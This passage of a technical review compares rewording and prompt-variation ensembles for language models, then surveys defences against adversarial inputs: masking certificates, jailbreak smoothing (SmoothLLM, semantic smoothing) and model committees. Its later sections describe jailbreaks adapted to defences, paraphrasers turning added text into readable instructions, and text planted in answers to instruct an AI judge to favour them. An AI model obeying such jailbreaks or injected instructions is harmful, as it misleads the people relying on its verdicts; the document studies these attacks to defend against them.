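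The paper's comparison of rewriters also suggests that rewording's lead over self-consistency may be smaller than in the main test. It repeats the test with Haiku, Sonnet or Opus (three sizes of Claude 4.5, from small to large) writing the rewordings while Haiku answers. The averages over the six benchmarks were 71.51%, 71.46% and 71.12%, so the larger models brought no benefit, at three to five times the price per rewriting call. The version with Haiku as rewriter is the same method as in the main test, where rewording averaged 71.9% and self-consistency 71.1%. Replacing 71.9% with 71.5% cuts the lead from 0.8 points to about 0.4. Several benchmark scores in the rewriter comparison can't come from a single run on 400 questions, so they may be averages over repeated runs, which would make them more reliable than the main test's scores.

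In the older test by Zhou and colleagues, rewordings by GPT-4 raised GPT-3.5-turbo's score by 4 points on MMLU and 6 on GSM8K. They raised Llama 2's score by 8 points on GSM8K but lowered it by 3 on MMLU. Each result comes from only 100 questions.

For Math500, Kozodoi and colleagues also tried every number of answers up to ten. Accuracy with rewording peaked at five answers, while self-consistency kept improving and almost caught up at ten. Rewording therefore reached a given accuracy with fewer answers, but its highest accuracy was barely above that of self-consistency. On MMLU, rewording was also ahead for most answer counts, but fell back at six.

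After including the cost of the rewriting call, the researchers calculate that rewording improves accuracy about 1.5 times as much per extra dollar as self-consistency does. This ratio depends on the accuracy gains, which are uncertain. If rewording gained 1.4 points instead of 1.79, as the comparison of rewriters suggests, the ratio would fall to about 1.2.

### Smaller gains for stronger models

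On MMMLU, Kozodoi and colleagues repeated the comparison with the two larger Claude 4.5 models (accuracy in percent).

| Method | Haiku | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | 79.75 | 85.50 | 88.25 |
| Self-consistency | 81.00 | 86.75 | 88.25 |
| Character noise | 81.25 | 86.75 | 87.00 |
| Rewording | 82.50 | 87.50 | 88.50 |
| Gain from rewording over one call | 2.75 | 2.00 | 0.25 |

Rewording's gain over one call shrinks from 11 questions with Haiku to one with Opus, and its lead over self-consistency shrinks from six questions to one. One benchmark isn't enough to tell whether this trend is real or due to chance, but stronger models have fewer errors to correct, and self-consistency gained nothing with Opus. Paying for a better model helped more than rewording did, since Haiku with six rewordings scored 3 points lower than Sonnet with one call.

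The researchers recommend the method for tasks where a model answers 40–80% of questions correctly. This is plausible, but little data supports it. Only MMMU and MMMLU fall in that range, and they gained 2.0 and 2.75 points. Math500, which started above the range at 89.6%, gained a similar 2.5 points.

No published work seems to have repeated the comparison with the models released since the Claude 4.5 family. All the tests also let the answering model reason only briefly. Models that write thousands of tokens before answering may correct some misreadings on their own, in which case rewording would help them less.

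### A clear loss in robot control

The clearest result against rewording comes from outside question answering. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (October 2026) tested OpenVLA, a language model adapted to steer a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. Its developers had trained each version on ten fixed instructions, one per task. At every step, the program collected several proposed movements and carried out the one closest to all the others, the equivalent of a majority vote.

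The test combined movements by the same rule whether they came from several wordings or one. Each method had 250 attempts at a set of simulated tasks.

| Proposed movements | Success |
|---|---|
| One, from the original instruction | 85.6% |
| Four random samples from the original | 86.4% |
| One each from the original and three rewordings | 68.8% |
| One, from a single rewording | 47.6% |
| One each from three rewordings | 53.2% |
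| Four random samples from a single rewording | 58.0% |

With four proposals each, resampling the original instruction scored 17.6 points higher than pooling it with three rewordings. In ordinary use, people don't know the exact instruction from the training data, so the last three rows are closer to their situation. In those rows, four proposals from one rewording scored higher than one from each of three rewordings, though the totals differ (four versus three). Choosing the rewording the model was most confident about gave 57.6%. Pooling did not significantly change the score of OpenVLA-OFT, a more capable version of the model, on this set of tasks, but lowered it by 4 points on another set where success depended more on the instruction.

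OpenVLA is an extreme case of a model that works best with the original wording. A chat model has seen requests in many forms, so rewording a request should hurt its performance much less. The researchers confirmed that training causes most of the drop. Before further training, switching to one rewording lowered OpenVLA's score by 38 points. After they trained it on the same demonstrations with varied instructions, the switch raised its score by 2 points. After the same amount of extra training with only the original instructions, the switch still lowered its score by 32 points.

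## Tests that change the instructions instead

Some ensembles keep the question fixed and vary the text around it. They may ask for a different method for each answer, show different worked examples, or change the template (the layout and labels). This removes most of the risk that the question's meaning will drift. But an instruction such as "work backwards" restricts the model's choice of method, which a rewording is not supposed to do. Changing the instructions can therefore raise or lower the average solve rate as well as make the errors less alike.

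Changing the instructions can have a large effect on accuracy, even for strong models. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge written proofs using three published grading prompts. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points at high reasoning effort. Under that prompt, models rejected too many correct proofs.

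Asking for variety can also reduce accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares two prompts on 80 mathematics problems, one asking for a single solution strategy and the other for several. Claude solved eight problems only when asked for a single strategy and one only when asked for several (p = 0.039), even though a problem counted as solved if any of the strategies gave the right answer. GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek showed no significant difference, and one result at this level among four models could be due to chance.

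### A weaker instruction can still help a vote

Suppose every question has two possible answers, and with the usual instruction the model solves each algebra question 90% of the time and each geometry question 40% of the time. With enough samples, a majority vote gets the algebra questions right and the geometry questions wrong. The table shows what happens when half the samples use a second instruction instead.

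| Second instruction's solve rates (algebra, geometry) | Solve rates of the mixture | Majority vote ends up right on |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, 90% | 65%, 65% | both |
| 20%, 80% | 55%, 60% | both |
| 80%, 30% | 85%, 35% | algebra only |

The instructions in the second and third rows have average solve rates of 50% and 55%, both below the usual instruction's 65%. Mixing in the 50% instruction still helps, because it succeeds on problems where the usual one fails. The 55% instruction is slightly worse on every problem, so mixing it in only lowers the solve rates.

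### Eight votes on olympiad problems

Nitarach tested such mixtures in April 2026 on 50 olympiad-level problems from an AI mathematics competition. The open model gpt-oss-120b generated up to eight answers per problem at a temperature of 1.0 and could run Python code as it worked. A program stopped the sampling early if four answers agreed, then took the entropy-weighted vote described earlier. Only the system prompt, the instructions that come before the question, changed between experiments.

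The original prompt instructed the model to work carefully, step by step. One alternative instructed it to calculate small cases and look for a pattern, another to work backwards from the constraints on the answer, and a third to classify the problem and apply the standard techniques for its type.

| Instructions for the eight answers | Problems solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Original for all | 39.3 (average of 21 runs) |
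| 5 original, 1 small cases, 1 backwards, 1 classify | 40 |
| 3 original, 2 small cases, 2 backwards, 1 classify | 40 |
| 2 of each | 38 |
| Small cases for all | 37 |
| Backwards for all | 39 |
| Classify for all | 36 |
| Write code first, for all | 41, 38 and 34 (three runs) |
| Write equations first, for all | 39 |

The scores don't support Nitarach's conclusion that more diversity leads to worse performance. The baseline runs ranged from 34 to 42, with a standard deviation of 1.7. All three mixtures scored within one standard deviation of the baseline average, and their own average, 39.3, is the same as the baseline's. Each mixture also ran only once, and single runs are noisy. The code-first prompt first scored 41, which looked like an improvement, but two repeats gave 38 and 34.

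Even with the three mixtures combined, the margin of error is about two problems either way, or 4 percentage points. Rewording the question usually gained one to three points in the tests in the last section, so this experiment would probably have missed an effect of that size.

The list of 21 baseline scores also doesn't match Nitarach's submission log, which contains only 18 baseline runs. The other three scores are 40, 40 and 38, the same as those of the three mixtures, so the list may include the mixtures by mistake. The average is 39.3 with or without them.

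The evidence that the alternative instructions were weaker is somewhat better. The seven runs that used one alternative for all eight answers averaged 37.7, or 1.6 problems below the baseline, a gap of about twice the standard error. This may be because the original prompt is about 50 lines long and includes advice on planning and checking, while the alternatives are only a few lines long. The original also includes instructions to consider several strategies, look at special cases and try working backwards if stuck. Mixing in the alternatives therefore removed useful advice from the prompts for some answers, and may have added few methods that the model wasn't already free to use.

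If each of the three mixtures had scored the weighted average of its prompts' scores, they would have solved 38.6, 38.2 and 37.8 problems. They solved 40, 40 and 38. The differences are within the noise, but there is no sign that mixing did harm beyond the weakness of the individual prompts.

### Does a high temperature already provide the variety?

According to Nitarach, the model already follows different lines of reasoning under a single prompt at a temperature of 1.0, so its errors differ and varied prompts add nothing. One experiment tested this explanation at a temperature of 0.5, where varied prompts should matter more. The equal mixture solved 36 problems and the original prompt alone solved 38. But these are again single runs, and the difference between two runs of the same system has a standard deviation of about 2.4 problems.

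The other support is an estimate of how strongly the votes on each problem are correlated. For v correct votes out of N, with p = v/N, Nitarach calculates

$$\hat\rho = \frac{\dfrac{v(v-1)}{N(N-1)} - p^2}{p(1-p)}$$

The numerator is the share of vote pairs in which both votes are correct, minus p², the share expected if votes were independent. All 19 estimates were negative, and Nitarach takes this to mean that varied prompts had no correlation left to remove.

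However, the formula gives a negative number for any set of votes. Substituting v = Np into the numerator gives

$$\frac{p(Np-1)}{N-1} - p^2 = \frac{p\,\bigl(Np-1-(N-1)p\bigr)}{N-1} = -\frac{p(1-p)}{N-1}$$

and dividing by p(1 − p) leaves

$$\hat\rho = -\frac{1}{N-1}$$

The number of correct votes cancels out, so with eight votes the estimate is −0.143 whether one vote is correct or seven are. It would still be −0.143 if a program copied one answer into four of the eight places, unless the votes were all right or all wrong. (In those cases the formula divides zero by zero, and Nitarach leaves them out.) Every value in the paper fits this rule: −0.5 for three votes, −0.25 for five, −0.143 for eight and −0.067 for sixteen. The values −0.167 and −0.1 correspond to seven and eleven votes, perhaps because some attempts gave no answer.

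The estimate is always negative because it takes p from the same votes that it compares in pairs. If six of eight votes are correct, the share is 75%. Without one of the correct votes, five of the remaining seven are correct, or 71%. The formula measures this small shortfall, which doesn't depend on how the model makes mistakes.

Even a valid estimate wouldn't show whether other instructions would help, because repeated answers to one problem under one prompt are independent at any temperature, including when most of them are wrong. Finding out requires comparing the solve rates and the most common wrong answers between instructions for each problem.

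Other research suggests that random sampling may not produce enough variety of method. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) argues that a higher temperature changes the tokens but not necessarily the approach. *GuidedSampling* extracted the main concept or theorem from 100 answers to each question and found fewer than three different concepts for 64% of the questions, and only one for 36.4%.

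In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) counted two correct solutions as different approaches if they used different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently or took a different viewpoint. They chose problems with at least three known approaches. Sixteen correct solutions from the small model Qwen2.5-7B covered 1.96 approaches on average, and 1.76 after standard reinforcement learning. Nitarach used a much larger model that could run code, so its answers may have varied more, but we can't tell from the vote scores.

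*Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) reports a diversity score of 50.4 for resampled reasoning, 53.5 after adding generic mathematical text to the prompt and 63.3 after adding different mathematical concepts. Training the model that suggested the concepts raised the score to 73.0. The score is based on embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers. Lee and colleagues found that, after light rewording, two solutions with the same approach can be further apart in embedding distance than two original solutions with different approaches. The increase from 50.4 to 73.0 may therefore partly reflect changes in wording and overstate the change in method.

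### Twelve checks of one proof

The proof-checking study gives the best evidence for varied instructions, and it includes gpt-oss-120b, the model that Nitarach used. The researchers noticed two common failures when smaller models judged flawed proofs. Sometimes a model repeated the faulty step and approved it, and sometimes it supplied a missing argument itself and then treated the proof as complete.

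gpt-oss-120b caught different errors with different prompts. In a preliminary search on 140 flawed proofs, it found 108 of the errors with the strictest single prompt and all but a few with a set of 12 prompts combined. Rejecting a proof whenever the model rejected it under any prompt would not work, though, because the model also rejected many correct proofs, up to 37.3% depending on the prompt. The researchers therefore ran a second search for prompts that work well in a vote.

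The resulting ensemble makes 12 calls, five with a general grading prompt and one with each of seven specialised prompts. One specialised prompt instructs the model to find the first invalid step, another to compare what the proof establishes with what the problem requires, and another to check the conditions of every theorem used. The ensemble accepts a proof if at least eight of the 12 calls accept it.

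On one set of proofs, the ensemble raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%. The share of proofs that received the same verdict in three separate runs rose from 76.8% to 92.0%. These gains come from comparing 12 calls with a single call, so they don't show how much the variety contributed.

Naik and colleagues also compared the varied ensemble with the best single prompt run 12 times, to match the number of calls. They gave the repeated prompt the voting threshold that worked best in hindsight, which favours repetition. On average over all the datasets, the ensemble was still more accurate and more repeatable for both models, Qwen3.5-35B and gpt-oss-120b. Combining all the prompts into one long prompt and running it once did about as well as an ordinary prompt, so the separate calls mattered.

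Better repeatability follows partly from arithmetic. If call j accepts a given proof with probability $q_j$ and the average over the N calls is $\bar q$, the number of acceptances has variance

$$N\bar q(1-\bar q) - \sum_{j=1}^{N}(q_j-\bar q)^2$$

With one repeated prompt, the second term is zero. With different prompts, the term reduces the variance, and it does so more the more the prompts differ, because the same prompts run every time. Suppose one prompt accepts a borderline proof two-thirds of the time. Twelve calls produce eight acceptances on average, which is the threshold, and three runs of the ensemble all give the same verdict 30% of the time. If eight prompts accept the proof 95% of the time and the other four accept it 10% of the time, the average is still eight, but three runs agree 46% of the time. The verdict is more stable, but it could also be wrong more consistently.

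The gain in accuracy needs another explanation, plausibly the variety of checks. A model given the same general prompt 12 times may overlook the same missing condition each time, whereas a prompt about theorem conditions directs the model to it. But better prompts may account for some of the gain. A coding agent refined the prompts over 30 rounds using 200 graded proofs, and the researchers then selected the final set using another 400. They don't specify whether the prompt they repeated 12 times came from this search or was one of the three published ones. Running the ensemble's own general prompt 12 times would show how much the seven specialised prompts add.

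The prompts seem to carry over to other models, since the search used only gpt-oss-120b but the ensemble improved all four open models. Someone without graded examples would have to write specialised prompts by guesswork, as Nitarach did.

### Different examples and templates

The worked examples in a prompt can also vary from one answer to the next. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) uses the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond to compare a fixed prompt with prompts built from similar questions. The table shows coverage in percent.

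| Answers per question | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | 65.2 | 72.7 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 85.9 |
| Examples from similar questions | 65.2 | 75.8 | 81.3 | 85.9 | 87.9 |

The lead with eight answers is 2 points, or four questions. As with MMLU-Pro, coverage means little here, since eight random guesses among four options would include the right one 90% of the time. The default temperature was 0.3, which limits how much resampled answers can vary.

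The paper also tests voting, which is more relevant to someone without an answer key. GPT-5 Nano answered each GPQA-Diamond question repeatedly until more than 75% of its answers agreed or it reached eight rounds. Adding similar questions as examples again gave higher accuracy than resampling with a fixed prompt.

Much of the benefit from examples seems to come from their content rather than their variety. On MinervaMath, a set of science and mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reasoning reached 52.9% coverage with a fixed prompt, 52.2% with randomly chosen examples and 66.2% with examples from similar questions. If variety were enough, the random examples should have helped too. The method also used the answer key to identify which earlier questions the model had solved, so its examples were mostly correct solutions to related problems. On a set of 60 deliberately dissimilar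 questions, choosing examples by similarity raised coverage only from 53.3% to 55.0%, a gain of one question.

Random examples helped some models. The paper reports that they raised coverage over a fixed prompt by 3.0 to 6.5 points on five benchmarks for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without reasoning. With reasoning on, the change ranged from −2.8 to +9.7 points. For GPT-5 Nano, a reasoning model, it was between −0.5 and +0.6 points on four benchmarks, and the figure for the fifth looks like a misprint. The fixed prompt contained no examples, so these gains combine the effect of adding examples with the effect of varying them.

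Pooling can also protect against one bad example. In *Stable LLM Ensemble*, Niimi (2025) asked Llama 3.1-8B to predict the star ratings of 1,000 restaurant reviews. Five prompts each contained one example review, and the final prediction was the median of the five ratings. With examples chosen to represent different groups of reviews and a temperature of 1.5, the prompts averaged 61.0% accuracy and their median scored 76.2%. One prompt scored only 27.5%, but taking the median limited its effect. At a temperature of 0.8, pooling raised accuracy only from 70.7% to 71.4%. At 1.5, five answers from the best prompt might have done as well as pooling, since that prompt scored 75.6% with one answer per review.

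Combining templates has a similar effect. *Mind Your Format* (2024) reports that ensembles of five templates raised the accuracy of all the models tested and, in most cases, made the results depend less on the choice of templates. Smaller ensembles were less reliable because a single poor template could lower their accuracy. The researchers also tried a majority vote over the predicted labels but dropped it because it worked badly on tasks with many labels.

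### When to vary the instructions

Using a variety of methods is useful in itself if it doesn't lower accuracy. Lee and colleagues compared sets of answers that were equal in size and had the same expected solve rate per answer. For three small models, the sets that included more approaches did better under a majority vote and had higher coverage. The difficulty is finding instructions that add approaches without lowering the solve rate.

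A checker makes it easier to vary the instructions, because a weak instruction wastes calls but can't outvote a right answer. In *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths* (2026), planning distinct lines of reasoning raised pass@64 over resampling by up to 6.7 points for 1.7-billion-parameter models and up to 3.4 points for 4-billion-parameter models, without training. A checker could also have helped in Nitarach's competition. The organisers found that gpt-oss-120b produced at least one right answer in 20 attempts on about 45.5 of the 50 problems, some six more than the average vote solved. Some of that gap exists because the vote used only eight attempts, and Nitarach didn't test whether mixed instructions would raise the number of problems with at least one right answer.

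When answers from different instructions are combined by vote, the instructions should either be about equally good or correct each other's errors. Prompts that check a proof for different kinds of mistake can correct each other because each may catch mistakes the others miss. General advice on how to solve a problem is less likely to correct errors, especially if the usual prompt already contains it.

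With graded questions, one can test this by drawing eight answers to each question under every instruction, then combining the stored answers into any mixture of eight votes without making more calls. Averaging over many random combinations removes much of the noise that made Nitarach's single runs hard to interpret. The mixture should then be compared with the best single instruction repeated eight times, on questions that weren't used to choose either. If no graded questions are available, repeating a prompt that already works well is the safer choice. Changing to a stronger model may bring a larger gain than either method. With eight answers per problem, gpt-oss-120b solved 39.3 of Nitarach's problems on average, while the smaller gpt-oss-20b solved 31.0.

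## Inputs altered to cause errors

An attacker might choose a wording to mislead the model, which nobody did in the tests so far. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a film review. A classifier (a program that assigns labels) built on BERT rated "The tenderness of the piece is still intact" as positive. When "untouched" replaced "intact", it rated the sentence as negative, although the meaning is the same.

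Repeated sampling is a weak defence because every sample comes from the altered text. If an alteration lowers the solve rate on a yes/no question from 90% to 30%, a majority vote of nine samples is right only 10% of the time, as in the earlier nine-vote example.

Changing the text again may correct the error, because many alterations work only in their exact form. If a rewording replaces "untouched", or a program hides the word, the classifier may give the right label again.

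### Voting over damaged copies

Randomised smoothing, a method from image recognition, uses this weakness of altered inputs:

1. Make many copies of the input, each with its own random changes.
2. Have the model answer each copy once.
3. Return the most common answer.

Zeng and colleagues' method is a reformulation ensemble with one answer per wording, except that the changes need not preserve the meaning. It masks words, replacing them with blanks. In their example, an attacker has changed "I really like the movie" to "I truly like this movie". Five copies of the altered sentence each keep three of its five words. The classifier labels three copies positive, including "I … like … movie", one negative and one neutral, so the majority label is positive.

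The team trained the classifier on masked texts so that it could classify texts with missing words. On AG News, a set of news items to sort by topic, an ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 93.9% to 15.8% when an attack replaced words with synonyms. Masking 90% of the words and voting over 100 copies gave 91.2% accuracy on unaltered texts and 55.1% under attack. Some of this protection may come from hiding information from the attacker, because the attack relies on small changes in the classifier's scores and a vote count mostly conceals them. When the defence averaged the scores instead of counting votes, accuracy under attack was 42.7%.

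### What a certificate promises

A defence that stops today's attacks may fail against tomorrow's. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change of a stated kind and size can alter the result. For random masking, a simple one follows from counting:

1. A text has h words. Each copy shows k of them, chosen at random, and masks the rest. An attacker replaces up to d words.
2. If a copy shows none of the replaced words, it is identical to the copy of the original text with the same words masked, so it gets the same label.
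3. The probability that a copy shows at least one replaced word is at most

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{h-d}{k}\bigg/\binom{h}{k}$$

4. Only those copies can change their label, so the attack can lower the winning label's share p by at most Δ. If p − Δ is above one half, the same label still wins.

Take a 40-word news item with 90% of its words masked, so that each copy shows four.

| Replaced words | Copies showing at least one | Share of votes needed |
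|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 19.2% | 69.2% |
| 3 | 27.7% | 77.7% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 85.5% |
| 5 | 42.7% | 92.7% |
| 6 | 49.3% | 99.3% |

If 95% of all possible copies get the label "sports", no replacement of five words can change the result. The argument also works in reverse, which matters because the user sees only the text that arrives. If that text was altered, a certificate calculated from it guarantees that the original would have received the same label, but not that the label is correct.

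The true share p is unknown, so the program estimates a lower limit from a sample of copies. If ten copies all agree, p is above 74% with 95% confidence, which is enough for a certificate covering two replaced words. If forty all agree, the lower limit is just above 92.7%, which is enough for five words, but if one of the forty disagrees, the certificate covers only four. Zeng and colleagues used 5,000 copies per text.

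They also used a less cautious formula, which multiplies Δ by β, the probability that a copy of the original text gets the winning label when it shows at least one of the words to be replaced. They estimated β from words chosen at random and found it was close to p. However, an attacker would choose the words that matter most, for which β may be higher, so their certified numbers may be somewhat too high. If p is 80% in the example above, their formula certifies four replaced words and the simple one certifies three.

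### Changes outside the guarantee

This certificate covers replaced words only. As Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, point out, a single inserted word makes it void. They delete words at random instead of masking them, which gives a guarantee against any mixture of insertions, deletions and replacements. If each word has probability $p_{\text{del}}$ of deletion, the winning label has share $p_1$ and the runner-up has share $p_2$, the result is safe against r such edits when

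$$p_{\text{del}}^{\,r} > \frac{2 + p_2 - p_1}{2}$$

With a deletion rate of 90% and shares of 95% and 5%, the right-hand side is 0.55. Since 0.9⁵ is 0.59 and 0.9⁶ is 0.53, the certificate covers five edits.

Long texts can lose a larger share of their words than short ones and still be recognisable, so in *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) adjust the deletion rate to the length of the text instead of using a fixed one. They report that the median number of altered texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by several million, so going by the counts in *CERT-ED*, this increase corresponds to four or five more edits.

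A certificate also doesn't distinguish harmless changes from meaningful ones. If it covers every one-word replacement, it covers replacing "good" with "bad", which makes the old label wrong. A classifier that labels short reviews correctly can't have such a certificate for a review whose verdict depends on one word.

### The cost on unaltered inputs

Heavier masking strengthens the guarantee but removes information the model needs. Zeng and colleagues measured both effects on AG News and on SST-2, the film-review sentences described earlier. The last column gives the number of replaced words for which at least half the texts had a certificate.

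| Test set | Words masked | Accuracy on unaltered texts | Certified replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 40% | 96.2% | 1 |
| | 80% | 92.0% | 3 |
| | 90% | 91.1% | 5 |
| | 95% | 85.8% | 5 |
| SST-2 | 30% | 92.4% | 1 |
| | 50% | 89.3% | 1 |
| | 80% | 81.4% | 2 |
| | 90% | 49.6% | none |

Many words in a news item point to its topic, so a few are often enough to identify it. The sentiment of a review may depend on one word, such as "love", which most copies won't show at a masking rate of 90%. *CERT-ED* reports the same contrast. On emails in a spam-detection dataset, random deletion lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, and the median certificate covered six edits. On film reviews of about the same length, it lowered accuracy by 5.2 points, and the median certificate covered two edits.

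Masking would do even more damage to mathematics problems. If a program masked 90% of the words in the problem about Nina's pens, no copy would contain enough information to solve it.

Lou, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *CR-UTP*, try to reduce this drawback by using several prompts. They study triggers, short sequences of words that cause errors in almost any text that contains them. Masking one word of a trigger may not disable it. To hide both words of a two-word trigger in more than half the copies, a program has to mask at least 71% of the words.

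Their method first uses a small set of labeled examples to search for additions to the prompt that help the model label heavily masked texts. It then labels each text by majority vote among the five best prompts. The table shows results for a RoBERTa model, a relative of BERT, on SST-2 with 70% of words masked. The team reports attack success as the share of altered texts on which the attack causes an error.

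| Defence | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, with trigger | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 53.8% | 91.9% |
| Masking, ordinary prompt | 80.9% or 70.5% | 56.8% | 85.3% |
| Masking, one improved prompt | 84.9% | 66.6% | 63.9% |
| Masking, five improved prompts | 85.7% | 73.0% | 50.6% |

The paper gives two figures for masking with an ordinary prompt. With either figure, most of the recovered accuracy on unaltered texts comes from finding a better prompt, and using five prompts adds less than a point. On two other test sets, using five prompts added 1.2 and 1.8 points.

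Five prompts seem to help more against the trigger. A single prompt from a simpler version of the search did better still, with 76.8% accuracy and 47.3% attack success, but it was less accurate than the five prompts on unaltered texts, at 81.9%. The benefit of pooling is clearer in a separate test, where Lou and colleagues chose groups of prompts with similar average accuracy. Using 50 prompts instead of one raised accuracy on unaltered texts from 83.2% to 87.8%.

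The certificate in *CR-UTP* comes from Zeng and colleagues, so it covers replaced words. It doesn't cover one of the tested attacks, which appends its trigger to the text.

Another defence pools over prompts without masking the input. In *SecPE*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) put the same input into several templates and add up the model's scores for each label, while keeping the text encrypted. They report better robustness than with a single prompt. But every template contains the full altered text, so the method depends on the alteration failing under some templates.

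### Changing characters or rewording requests

Chatbots face a different kind of attack, called a jailbreak, in which someone words a harmful request so that the model answers it instead of refusing. SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, makes N copies of the request and changes random characters in each. As *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes it, a second program judges whether each response complies with a harmful request. If the share that comply exceeds a chosen threshold, the method returns one of those responses. Otherwise, it returns one that doesn't comply. The vote is only on whether the model complied, so the program doesn't have to match free-form responses.

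Random character changes can also make an ordinary request hard to read. In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) therefore had the model reword each copy of the request instead. They tried seven kinds of change, including paraphrasing, summarising, translating and correcting spelling. They also trained a small network to choose the kind of change for each request.

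The table shows results for Vicuna-13B, an open model from 2023. The first three columns give the percentage of 50 harmful requests that succeeded. "Fixed" attacks were prepared against the undefended model, and "adapted" ones against the defended model. The last column gives the percentage of responses to ordinary requests that met all the stated requirements.

| Defence | Fixed, nonsense text added | Fixed, readable | Adapted, readable | Ordinary requests |
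|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 76 | 46.8 |
| SmoothLLM (swapped characters) | 0 | 46 | 48 | 18.7 |
| One paraphrase, no vote | 20 | 36 | 70 | 29.8 |
| Vote over paraphrases | 12 | 40 | 64 | 40.7 |
| Vote over summaries | 4 | 28 | 38 | 29.1 |
| Vote, network chooses the changes | 2 | 20 | 34 | 44.2 |

Paraphrasing did much less damage to ordinary requests than swapping characters, but it wasn't a stronger defence overall. Voting over paraphrases gave about the same protection as a single paraphrase, with differences of two to four requests out of 50. This suggests that rewording, rather than voting, provided most of the protection, although a different model may have written the single paraphrase.

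When the attack was adapted to the defence, voting over paraphrases prevented only six of the 38 successes against the undefended model. Summaries did better, probably because they leave out much of the misleading context, but they also leave out details of ordinary requests. The trained network avoids some of this loss by choosing summaries mostly for suspicious requests and lighter changes for ordinary ones. Its training data included examples of two of the three attacks in the study, so it may do worse against unfamiliar ones. Even with this defence, 34% of the adapted attacks succeeded.

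A paraphraser can also carry the hostile text into the new version. Ji and colleagues examined 100 paraphrases of requests with nonsense text added, and the added text disappeared in only 17. In the other 83, the paraphraser turned it into a readable instruction, such as a demand for a certain tone or output format. The paraphraser is a language model that reads the attack, so the attack can influence what it writes.

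The masking certificate doesn't extend to paraphrasing. The proof relies on copies in which the altered words are masked and so have no effect. A paraphraser reads every word, so one altered word could affect all the copies. *MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) avoids this by first masking 30% of the words, then having a model fill the gaps from the words that remain. *CluCERT* (2025) also masks random words and replaces them with similar ones. Masking before paraphrasing would also preserve the guarantee, provided that the paraphraser saw only the masked copy.

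### Newer versions for generated text

Work from 2025 extends smoothing to generated text but doesn't settle whether changing characters or paraphrasing works better for current models. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) adds noise to the numerical representation of the prompt instead of changing its text. The model processes several noisy versions in parallel, and a vote across their predictions selects each token of a single response. Voting can stop after the first few tokens to save computation, since a response that begins as a refusal usually continues as one. The method requires access to the model's internals, which someone buying calls doesn't have.

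Certificates for generated text are possible if another program sorts the responses into a few classes, such as harmful and harmless. The guarantee then covers the class but not the wording or accuracy of the response. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this for models that read images and text. It notes that standard certificates need tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy copies per input, and studies how much of the guarantee remains with fewer. With 40 calls, a user could get at most a weak guarantee, or one that requires nearly all the responses to fall in the same class.

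### Committees of different models

Another defence is to give the same text to several different models. Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), tests this on language models that judge other models' answers. An attacker can add text to an answer to distort the verdict, for example by instructing the judge to favour that answer. The strongest attack succeeded 73.8% of the time against Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. With a committee of seven different models deciding by majority vote, the success rate fell to 19.3%.

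Seven votes from Gemma alone would probably have increased the error rate, because its solve rate under attack is below 50%. If its errors were independent, the majority would be wrong 92% of the time. Maloyan therefore attributes the gain to the differences between the committee's members.

A committee gives the same altered text to several models, and the defence works if most of them resist the alteration. A reformulation ensemble instead gives one model several rewordings of the text, so it works if most of the rewordings remove or weaken the alteration. A committee's success is therefore not evidence that rewording works.

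Some of the committee's advantage may come from including better judges. If all seven members had been equally vulnerable and had erred independently, an attack success rate of 19.3% would mean each was fooled about 35% of the time, less than half as often as Gemma. The errors of real committees are also correlated, since up to 62.6% of attacks transferred from one open model to another. Proprietary models resisted the attacks better than open ones. A single judge fooled less than 19% of the time would do better than this committee with one call instead of seven.

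## Disagreement between wordings as a warning

Pooling several wordings can be useful even when it doesn't improve the answer, because disagreement between them can show that the answer is doubtful. Agreement among samples of one wording is a weaker sign of correctness than it seems. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a wording 95% of the time, eight samples will all give that answer about two times in three, and further samples will mostly repeat it.

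*SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which GPT-3 was asked "Will Jay-Z reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar?" It answered "No" with 92% probability, although Jay-Z is much older. Two of four rewordings produced "Yes" and two produced "No", each with at least 83% probability. Resampling any one of these wordings would have suggested near certainty. A majority vote over all five would have returned the wrong answer, but the three-to-two split would have shown that it was unreliable.

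### Scoring the agreement

The simplest score is the share of answers that match the winner. If $v_a$ of the N answers are equal to a, the share of answer a is $f_a = v_a/N$ and the score is the largest $f_a$. The alternative is the entropy of the shares:

$$H = -\sum_a f_a \log_2 f_a$$

Disagreement is 0 when all the answers match and rises as they spread over more alternatives. For example, a model might give answer A in all eight samples of the original wording, but in only four of eight when each answer comes from a different wording.

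| Eight answers | Share of the winner | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording: A eight times | 100% | 0 |
| Eight wordings: A four times, B four times | 50% | 1 |
| Eight wordings: A four times, B twice, C and D once | 50% | 1.75 |
| Eight wordings: A four times, four others once each | 50% | 2 |

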